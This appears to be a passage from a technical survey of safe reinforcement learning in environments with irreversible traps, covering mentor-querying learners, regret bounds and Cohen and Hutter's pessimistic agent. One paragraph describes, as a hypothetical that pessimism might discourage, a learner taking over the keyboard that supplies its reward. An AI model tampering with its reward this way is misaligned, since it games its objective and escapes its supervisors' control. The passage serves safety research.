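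For such cases, Plaut and colleagues argue that the distance between states should reflect the differences that matter. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, a good encoding would not place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together. The learner does not need to know L or the encoding, as long as it can measure how far the present state is from earlier ones.

### The test for unfamiliar states

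The learner keeps a list of states in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, along with the action the mentor took in each. In each new state, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The learner finds the nearest state on the list in which the mentor took that action. If this state is more than ε away, the learner asks the mentor for help and copies the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

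The learner compares the current state only with states where the mentor took the action being considered, because a nearby state where the mentor braked is no evidence that accelerating is safe. Under local generalization, an action that passes the test adds at most Lε to the risk, even if the mentor would have chosen differently. In Heaven or Hell, the list is empty at the start, so the learner asks the mentor on the first step and follows the mentor to Heaven.

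### A product of survival chances

Online learning usually adds up the payoffs from all steps. Plaut and colleagues instead define the payoff on each step as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. With a payoff of 0.9999 on each of 10,000 steps, the average loss per step is only 0.0001, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 37%.

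They therefore require *subconstant* regret, meaning that total regret, not just average regret, tends to zero as the planned run gets longer. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. The learner never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. A driver, for example, sees whether a crash happened but not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues prove that a mentor and local generalization cannot guarantee that a learner avoids catastrophe if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of steps. In the worst case, its regret tends to 1, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

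The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. The other action is safe at the edges of the section but slightly dangerous in the middle, so the example still satisfies local generalization. States are drawn uniformly at random from the interval.

Suppose L = 1, there are about 31,600 sections, and a learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has information about at most about 3% of the sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of about 8 in a million, but the learner makes nearly half a million of them, so its chance of survival is about 2%. Knowing L and the full sequence of states in advance would not help.

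### When a few answers are enough

The example works because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern across the sections. For a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that contains the mentor's. They measure simplicity in two ways, most easily described for two actions:

- The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible predictor of the mentor's actions, if the predictor sees the right answer after every step.
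- The *VC dimension* is the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of actions.

The rule "brake if the gap is below some unknown distance" has VC dimension 1. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing gaps between the largest one where the mentor is known to brake and the smallest one where the mentor is known not to.

If only the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also needs *smooth* states, meaning that no region may have more than 1/σ times its probability under some fixed baseline distribution. This is a strong requirement for a physical machine. If the baseline is uniform and the machine's next position always lies within a thousandth of the state space, 1/σ is at least 1,000, and it is infinite if the machine moves with perfect precision. It remains an open question whether a finite VC dimension is enough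 without smoothness.

Under either condition, their algorithm has total regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) after T steps and asks the mentor about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, up to constants and logarithmic factors. But a learner can avoid every catastrophe by doing nothing useful. They closed by asking whether a learner could also earn high reward in a single run of an MDP with irreversible actions, while consulting the mentor less and less often.

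### Three reductions

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) answers yes. The proof starts with an algorithm for an easy problem and converts it three times, each time into an algorithm for a harder problem. The example below ignores constants and uses a million steps, two dimensions, states at most 1 apart, L = 1 and a Littlestone dimension of d = 1.

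The starting algorithm sees the mentor's action after every step and makes at most d mistakes. In the new version, the learner asks the mentor with probability k/T on each step and passes only those steps to the algorithm. Because the sampled steps are typical of the rest, the expected number of mistakes over the whole run is at most dT/k. With k = 100,000 questions, this bound is 10 mistakes.

Standard algorithms that don't assume the mentor's policy is in the class have regret of order √k, which would allow about 3,160 mistakes here, too many for the final step.

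To limit the danger from its few mistakes, the learner now adds the test for unfamiliar states, with ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), or 0.01. Each of the 10 mistakes then adds at most 0.01 to the danger, for a total of at most 0.1. The test also leads to extra questions about unfamiliar states where the learner's proposal was right. Each such state is more than ε away from every earlier one with the same mentor action, so a bounded region has room for only about 1/ε², or 10,000, of them per action.

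**From little danger to high reward.** The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. It proves that if any learner's total danger is small enough under every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, that learner also earns nearly as much as the mentor in an MDP. Local generalization now applies to transitions, so the mentor's actions for two nearby states must lead to similar distributions of next states when both are taken in the same state.

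### The mentor's separate path

In this MDP problem, the mentor and the learner start in the same state, but each then follows its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the mentor earns 1 more on every step after the first, so the learner's regret is T − 1. Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts:

- *State-based regret* is the mentor's reward on its own path minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the learner visits.
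- *Action-based regret* is what the mentor's actions would earn in the learner's states minus what the learner earns there.

In Hell the action-based part is zero, as are the earlier measures that start from the learner's own states, so the entire regret of T − 1 is state-based. Standard online learning has no state-based regret because it compares the learner and the best policy on the same states.

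The action-based part is at most the number of mistakes, which is 10 in the example. For the state-based part, Plaut and colleagues use the fact that the learner never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them. The bound of 0.1 on total danger therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

The payoff is the probability that the next state falls in a chosen set. The bound then limits how much the learner's total mistakes over the run can lower its chance of being in that set, compared with the mentor's. This holds for any set, so the learner's and the mentor's state distributions differ by at most 0.1 at every step. Rewards are at most 1, so the learner loses at most 0.1 per step on average, or 100,000 over the run.

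A single mistake may put the learner on a worse path for the rest of the run, and the proof allows for this at every step. Only 10 mistakes, each with a danger of at most 0.01, can therefore produce a regret bound of 100,000.

### How much asking the theorem permits

The main theorem (Theorem 10) combines the three reductions. Regret is at most of order

L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of questions is at most of order

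T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + average of (diameter)ⁿ).

Here the diameter is the largest distance between any two states the learner visits, and d is either the Littlestone or the VC dimension. The 1/σ terms disappear if the Littlestone dimension is finite. The next table shows only the exponent of T.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Questions in a million steps | Steps until average regret is 0.1 |
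|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 31,600 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 10²⁰² |

In two dimensions, the learner asks the mentor for help on one step in ten, and in ten dimensions it asks on more than half. At a thousand steps per second, the ten-dimensional learner would need more than 20 times the age of the universe to bring the bound on average regret down to 0.1. The share of steps on which it asks for help does tend to zero, but too slowly to reduce a supervisor's work in practice.

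The omitted factors make this worse. In ten dimensions, doubling the diameter means it takes 1,024 times as many questions to cover the space, which pushes the bound past a million. The log T factor can be dropped when the Littlestone dimension is finite, but where it remains, 10²² becomes about 10⁷¹, even with d = 1 and the 1/σ term ignored.

The rate is slow because the learner has to cover an n-dimensional space, not because of traps. According to Plaut and colleagues, a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko for infinite-state problems where every error is recoverable has the same exponent. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with recorded data, which would replace many of the questions. Their new method also needs fewer questions than the one in their earlier paper, which needed about 251,000 in a million steps in two dimensions. However, the earlier bound on danger was slightly lower (0.063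 compared with 0.1).

### What the mentor and the designer must provide

The learner's benchmark is the mentor, not the best possible policy. If the mentor always presses the idle button on the three-button machine, a learner that idles forever has no regret. Unlike Kosoy's learner, this one doesn't use the rewards to improve on its mentor. The guarantee is also trivial if the mentor is dangerous. In their earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system.

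The designer also has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's exact policy. Otherwise, the test for unfamiliar states still limits the danger of each mistake to Lε, but nothing limits the number of mistakes, so the total danger has no guaranteed limit. In the two-dimensional example, a million mistakes at 0.01 each would add up to 10,000.

*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates how much depends on this assumption, which it describes as unreasonable for human experts. In its setting, a learner seeks a nearly optimal policy for episodes of H steps. For any number C up to 2^H, there is a class of C policies and an expert outside it such that the learner must query either the expert or a simulator on the order of C times. At H = 20, C can be about a million. The learner needs this many queries even though the expert reports the exact long-run value of any action,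 which is more information than a mentor provides.

A policy class can be known and still be hard to search. For the smooth case, Plaut and colleagues' concrete algorithm replaces the class with a finite approximation of up to (41T)^d policies and keeps a weight for each. With a million steps, that is up to 41 million policies for d = 1 and about 10⁷⁶ for d = 10. They acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

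The designer has to set k and ε for a particular run length. Plaut and colleagues write that a standard doubling trick removes this requirement. The learner would run the algorithm for a short period, then restart it for twice as long, and keep doubling, without resetting the environment. This works when early losses become negligible over the whole run, but it seems to fail when the early danger is a trap. If the first period in the two-dimensional example lasts a million steps, the bound allows a danger of 0.1 in that period. That 0.1 doesn't shrink as the run continues, so the resulting regret bound is linear.

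The learner must also measure distances exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 experiment by Czempin and colleagues that suggests how far existing detectors are from perfect. The experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right wall. In the test the coin was somewhere else, and the agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of the episode.

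The more sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were asking when the agent gave no action a high probability and asking with a fixed probability on every step. Plaut points out that the second method works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun, so the agent can safely ask late. In a world with traps, the agent has to ask before it makes the mistake.

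Both theorems also assume that a mentor is always available. The learner cannot learn from a near miss, whereas a person who recovers from food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Plaut lists a 2026 paper with Liaw on theoretical guarantees for learning without asking for help.

### Risk-averse learners

Plaut and colleagues state their reward guarantee for expected return only, but two steps of their proof also support a guarantee for CVaR. Imagine that the learner and the mentor have the same luck until one of the learner's mistakes first leads it to a different state. The expected number of mistakes is at most dT/k and each separates the paths with probability at most Lε, so the chance that the paths ever separate is at most δ = LεdT/k, which is 0.1 in the example. As long as they stay together, the learner earns at most 1 less than the mentor for each mistake. With the formula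 for CVaR as a maximum over c, this gives

CVaR of the mentor's return − CVaR of the learner's return ≤ (δT + expected number of mistakes)/τ.

Average CVaR regret therefore tends to zero for any fixed τ. Unlike the corresponding result for Kosoy's learner, the formula has no extra term for lucky runs, because this learner copies the whole distribution of the mentor's returns. The learner also copies the mentor's attitude to risk, so it learns to prefer a certain 0.5 per step to a gamble with a mean of 0.51 if the mentor does. If the mentor takes the gamble, the learner may end up with nothing and still have no regret, because the mentor's CVaR is low.

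The next table combines δ with the earlier thresholds for a 10% loss, assuming the mentor always earns the maximum, a learner that leaves the mentor's path earns nothing, and L = d = 1.

| Risk measure | Permitted δ | Run length, 2 dimensions | Run length, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 10⁶ | 10²² |
| Entropic, β = 1/T | 0.061 | 2 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| CVaR, τ = 0.05 | 0.005 | 6 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ |
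| EVaR, α = 0.05 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10⁸⁶ | About 10³¹⁷ |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | About e^(−0.09T) | Never | Never |

With a fixed β, the bound again guarantees an entropic score that grows only with log T. In the two-dimensional example with β = 0.1, the guaranteed score is about 23 out of a possible million. As with Kosoy's η, making ε exponentially small would not help, because almost every state would then be unfamiliar and the learner would ask the mentor on nearly every step.

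In principle, a learner can avoid all mistakes even when no state repeats, provided the mentor's policy is deterministic and belongs to a known finite class. The learner asks the mentor whenever the policies that fit all the answers so far disagree about what to do, and otherwise takes the action they agree on. Each answer rules out at least one policy, so with N policies the learner asks at most N − 1 times and has zero regret for every β. This needs neither local generalization nor a known run length, but a class of a million policies could require 999,999 questions.

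## Does pessimism over hypotheses keep a learner out of traps?

A learner that asks its mentor whenever the candidate policies disagree can avoid every mistake, but it needs a finite list of policies. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many candidate environments, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history. Its learner judges each plan by the worst of the environments it still considers likely. It needs neither a finite set of states nor a measure of distance between them.

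### The worst of the likely models

The learner starts with a prior over a countable set of possible environments, called world-models, and a separate prior over a countable set of policies that the mentor might follow. It updates both by Bayes' rule. On each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones, adding one at a time until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. (This β has nothing to do with risk aversion.)
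2. For each deterministic policy, it finds the lowest expected discounted return under any kept model. It then picks the policy for which this figure is highest. The figure is the *pessimistic value*, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were right.
4. It lets the mentor act if that amount exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It also lets the mentor act whenever the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

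In Heaven or Hell, with a threshold of 0.9 and two equally likely models, the first model contributes only 0.5, so the learner keeps both. Each action leads to Hell under one of the models, so both actions have a worst-case value of 0 and the mentor decides. If the mentor knows the right action, the learner reaches Heaven.

At odds of 95 to 5 in favour of A, model A alone exceeds the threshold, so the learner drops B. Action 1 then has a pessimistic value of 1, which no mentor could improve on, so the learner takes that action without asking. If the odds are accurate, the learner has a 5% chance of going to Hell.

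The table assumes a mentor who knows the right action. For comparison, the last column gives the CVaR of action 1 computed over the learner's uncertainty about the environment.

| Probability of A | Worst kept value of action 1, β = 0.9 | Who chooses | Chance of Hell | CVaR over models, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Mentor | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | Mentor | 0 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 1 | Learner | 9% | 0.1 |
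| 0.95 | 1 | Learner | 5% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | Learner | 1% | 0.9 |

At exactly 0.9 the learner still keeps both models, because the total has to exceed the threshold. Just above 0.9 it drops B, however bad B is, because the threshold lets it ignore models that together hold less than a tenth of its probability. The learner is therefore pessimistic only about models it considers likely, whereas CVaR concentrates on the worst tenth of cases.

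Because the threshold applies to complete world-models, the learner can account for small risks that accumulate over many choices. Suppose it faces ten Heaven-or-Hell choices in a row, each with independent odds of 95 to 5. The model in which every likely action is right has a probability of 0.599. Each model with exactly one exception has a probability of about 0.032, so the learner must add all ten of these to the first model to bring the total above 0.9. One of the ten makes the likely action fatal at the first choice, so the learner asks the mentor there.

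The restriction to deterministic policies also matters. Cohen and Hutter justify it on the grounds that some deterministic policy is always optimal, which is true for a single known model but not for the worst of several. A fair coin toss between the two actions has a worst-case value of 1/2, while either action alone has 0. If the learner could toss a coin, its pessimistic value would no longer be 0 and it would usually act without the mentor. With even odds on the mentor's two possible policies and a margin between 0 and 2, it would ask the mentor with probability 12.5% and go to Hell about 44% of the time.

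This kind of pessimism guards against ignorance about the environment, but not against randomness within it. In the earlier choice between a certain 0.5 per step and a 51% chance of 1 per step, a learner with a single model of the gamble calculates an expected value of 0.51 and accepts a 49% chance of permanent ruin. If the learner instead gives 51% probability to a model in which the gamble always yields 1 and 49% to a model in which it always yields 0, it keeps both models. The gamble's worst-case value is then 0, so the learner chooses the certain 0.5. The optimistic risk-averse algorithms, by contrast, avoid randomness but seek out what they don't know.

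### Pessimism without a mentor

Without a mentor, the learner has no way to choose between the two actions when the odds are even. If a safe alternative exists, the learner may take it forever, even if it is mediocre.

An example from Cohen and colleagues shows how strong this effect is. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The learner assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and the remaining 1/4 to it switching to 1 at some later step. For a learner that maximizes expected value with a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the learner tries it at step 100 and gets 0, trying again is no longer worth the lost reward.

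A pessimistic learner never tries the second action. The model in which that action never gives a reward is the most probable, so the learner keeps that model at every threshold. Under that model, a single attempt lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.45. The first action gives the same reward in every model, so the learner's observations never change how probable it considers each model. If the second action gave a reward from the start, the learner would have a regret of 500 over 1,000 steps.

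This example has no trap, and a failed attempt loses only half a unit of reward. Pessimism therefore keeps the learner from experiments that risk only a small loss as well as those that risk a trap, and the learner's regret can grow linearly even when every mistake is recoverable.

### Doing as well as the mentor from here on

With a mentor, Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance. They assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior probability, that the discount factor is fixed below 1, and that every reward the learner actually receives is at least some positive amount. Then, with probability 1:

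- The value of the learner's own policy, measured from the current history, is in the limit at least as high as the value of the mentor's policy from the same history.
- The probability that the learner asks the mentor on a given step tends to zero.

The proof relies on all the kept models eventually predicting the results of the learner's behaviour almost correctly. If the mentor could keep doing noticeably better than the learner, the learner would keep asking, and would learn both what the mentor does and what results. It could then do as well without the mentor.

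Neither result specifies how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite-time performance bound for environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction error. They note that traps make regret bounds impossible.

Heaven or Hell fits these assumptions if Hell gives a reward of 0.01 per step. With a reward of 0, the pessimistic value would stay at 0 and the learner would ask for help on every step in Hell. Suppose the odds are 95 to 5 for A but B is true. The learner takes action 1 and receives 0.01 per step from then on. The mentor could do no better from Hell, so the learner meets the guarantee perfectly. But over 1,000 steps, its regret compared with a mentor who would have gone to Heaven is 990.

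Plaut and colleagues therefore place this guarantee alongside asymptotic optimality, which also takes earlier catastrophes as given.

The result at even odds also depended on Hell's reward being exactly zero. If the reward is 0.01 instead, both actions have a pessimistic value of 0.01, so the rule that always calls the mentor no longer applies. With the same odds on the mentor's policy as before, the learner calls the mentor about a quarter of the time and otherwise has no reason to prefer either action. Its chance of ending up in Hell, averaged over the two environments, is about 38%.

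### Events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem uses a much richer set of world-models, so that one of them again predicts zero reward. For any event E, such as a particular kind of accident, a *doomed copy* of the true environment behaves exactly like the original until E happens, after which every reward is 0. The theorem requires the learner's set to contain every world-model within some limit on computing time and memory, including the true one. Deciding whether an action brings about E must also be possible within a slightly tighter limit, so that the set contains the doomed copy too.

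Under these conditions, the probability that the learner is ever the one to cause E for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the doomed copy's prior probability. If w is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the limit is 1%. This covers the learner's entire lifetime without any resets. The proof has four steps:

- Until E happens, the doomed copy and the true environment make identical predictions. No observation can therefore change the ratio of their probabilities.
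- The learner keeps the doomed copy as long as its probability exceeds 1 − β.
- Under the doomed copy, any deterministic policy that causes E immediately has a value of 0. The learner chooses another policy if one has a positive pessimistic value, and otherwise calls the mentor.
- The protection can fail only if misleading observations make the true environment, and its copy with it, seem too unlikely. The probability that the true environment ever falls to a hundredth of its prior probability is at most 1%.

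A learner can satisfy the value guarantee by matching its mentor from inside Hell, but this theorem limits the chance that the learner takes itself there. Nobody has to describe E or even recognise it when it happens. If the mentor would never cause E in any situation the learner reaches, E probably never happens. As a corollary, when β tends to 1, the learner almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided such actions are easy enough to identify. Kosoy's algorithm enforces much the same rule through an explicit check.

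Cohen and Hutter also suggest that pessimism could discourage a learner from tampering with its reward. Suppose the learner can't tell whether its reward is the number someone types on a keyboard or the satisfaction of the people supervising it. Taking over the keyboard would earn a high reward under the first model and a low one under the second. A pessimistic learner that keeps both models would use the lower prediction to value tampering. They warn that this argument has not been made rigorous.

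The safety theorem covers only steps on which the learner acts, and another of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows why this matters. A mentor tosses a fair coin on every step, with a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails, for an average of 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner's long-run share of heads is strictly above one half at every threshold. Alternating between heads and tails would not be enough, because at a discount factor of 0.9 the discounted average reward from each tails onward would be only 0.737, below the mentor's 0.75.

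Now let E be the event that an observer becomes 99% sure the coin is slightly biased. E is unlikely if the mentor acts alone, but it eventually happens with probability 1 if the learner is involved. If β is close enough to 1, the learner almost certainly doesn't take the step that first convinces the observer, so one of the mentor's ordinary tosses almost certainly does. Similarly, a learner could approach a trap without entering it and then hand control to a mentor who would never have come so close. As with Kosoy's advisor, the mentor has to be safe in states it would not have reached alone.

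### What a higher threshold costs

Under ordinary uncertainty, a learner doesn't need very many observations to exceed a high threshold. Suppose it starts from even odds and each observation doubles the odds in favour of the true environment. It then needs 4 observations to exceed a threshold of 0.9 and 20 to exceed 0.999999.

Doomed copies are harder to dismiss because the learner gets no evidence against them until E happens without the predicted disaster. In practice, the learner has to wait for the mentor to cause E. After that, the theorem no longer protects against E happening again.

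The designer needs some idea of how simple the event is, but doesn't need to describe it. Suppose the prior halves a model's probability for every extra bit in its description, and E takes 20 bits to describe. The doomed copy is then about a millionth as probable as the true environment. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true environment starts with a high probability. If that probability is 0.5, limiting the risk to 1% requires 1 − β to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. At that threshold, the learner also leaves the first occurrence of up to a million other equally simple events to the mentor, and most of them may be harmless.

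In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic learner would need more observations before it started acting. He also thinks it would almost certainly be less likely to exceed human performance, though he has not tried to prove this. The paper offers some reason for optimism, since people often fail to notice patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and a learner with a threshold below 99% could exploit them. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and leave experiments for later. Their algorithm is practical only for very simple sets of models.

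A fixed threshold doesn't produce a no-regret guarantee, because the limit on the trap probability, (1 − β)/w, doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. A risk-averse learner needs an even higher threshold. To keep the loss from a trap to 10% of the return, 1 − β must be 20 times smaller for CVaR at τ = 0.05 than for the mean. For entropic risk with a fixed parameter of 0.1, the permitted trap probability over 10,000 steps is about 10⁻³⁹¹. With a threshold high enough to meet that limit, a learner would keep almost every hypothesis that includes a danger and would depend on the mentor for an extremely long time.

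### Why curiosity is fatal

Unless near-maximal rewards are available forever, a strongly asymptotically optimal learner eventually causes every event that stays within its reach. Cohen and colleagues prove this by supposing that the learner tries some course of action nine times and never again. Some computable environment matches everything the learner has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth attempt. An asymptotically optimal learner has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. If one of these courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the learner each time, the learner has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

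The result for weakly asymptotically optimal learners is slightly milder, because the learner may escape destruction if the opportunities for it become too rare to make up a lasting share of all steps. But Cohen and colleagues add that existing asymptotically optimal designs try everything even when near-maximal rewards are available. They consider this more significant than the familiar fact that no-regret algorithms for ergodic worlds fall into traps, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret.

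Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem and this result thus both start from a possibility that the learner's observations have not ruled out. A curious learner must try an untested action to find out whether it leads to Heaven, whereas a sufficiently pessimistic learner must allow for the chance that it leads to Hell.

Cohen and colleagues propose a compromise called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The probability that it asks the mentor for help depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. Otherwise, it maximizes expected reward according to its beliefs. Mentee has the same two limiting guarantees as the pessimistic learner, but no counterpart to the theorem on unprecedented events. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken generalization.

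In one experiment, Mentee ran on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked the mentor for help on about 7% of steps.

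### Two uses of the worst case

Infra-Bayesian learners also maximize a worst-case value, but Kosoy, who had read part of the paper, told Cohen she thought the two approaches were very different. She saw pessimism as a way to avoid traps while assuming realizability, and infra-Bayesianism as a way to drop that assumption, which is, to a first approximation, separate from the problem of traps. Cohen agreed that his results assume realizability and that some of them concern traps. But he pointed out that his rule for picking actions resembles infra-Bayesianism regardless of what the theorems cover, so he and Kosoy were proving very different things about similar objects.

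The sets also differ. Nature can choose anew from a credal set on every round, whereas Cohen and Hutter's set consists of complete environments, one of which is assumed to be true. The learner revises this set after every observation. Their proofs require the true environment to keep a positive probability throughout the run. If the true environment was never among the world-models, the doomed copy may be missing too, and the theorem no longer limits the risk of a first catastrophe. Kosoy acknowledged that both formalisms maximize a minimum and thought there might be a way to merge them.
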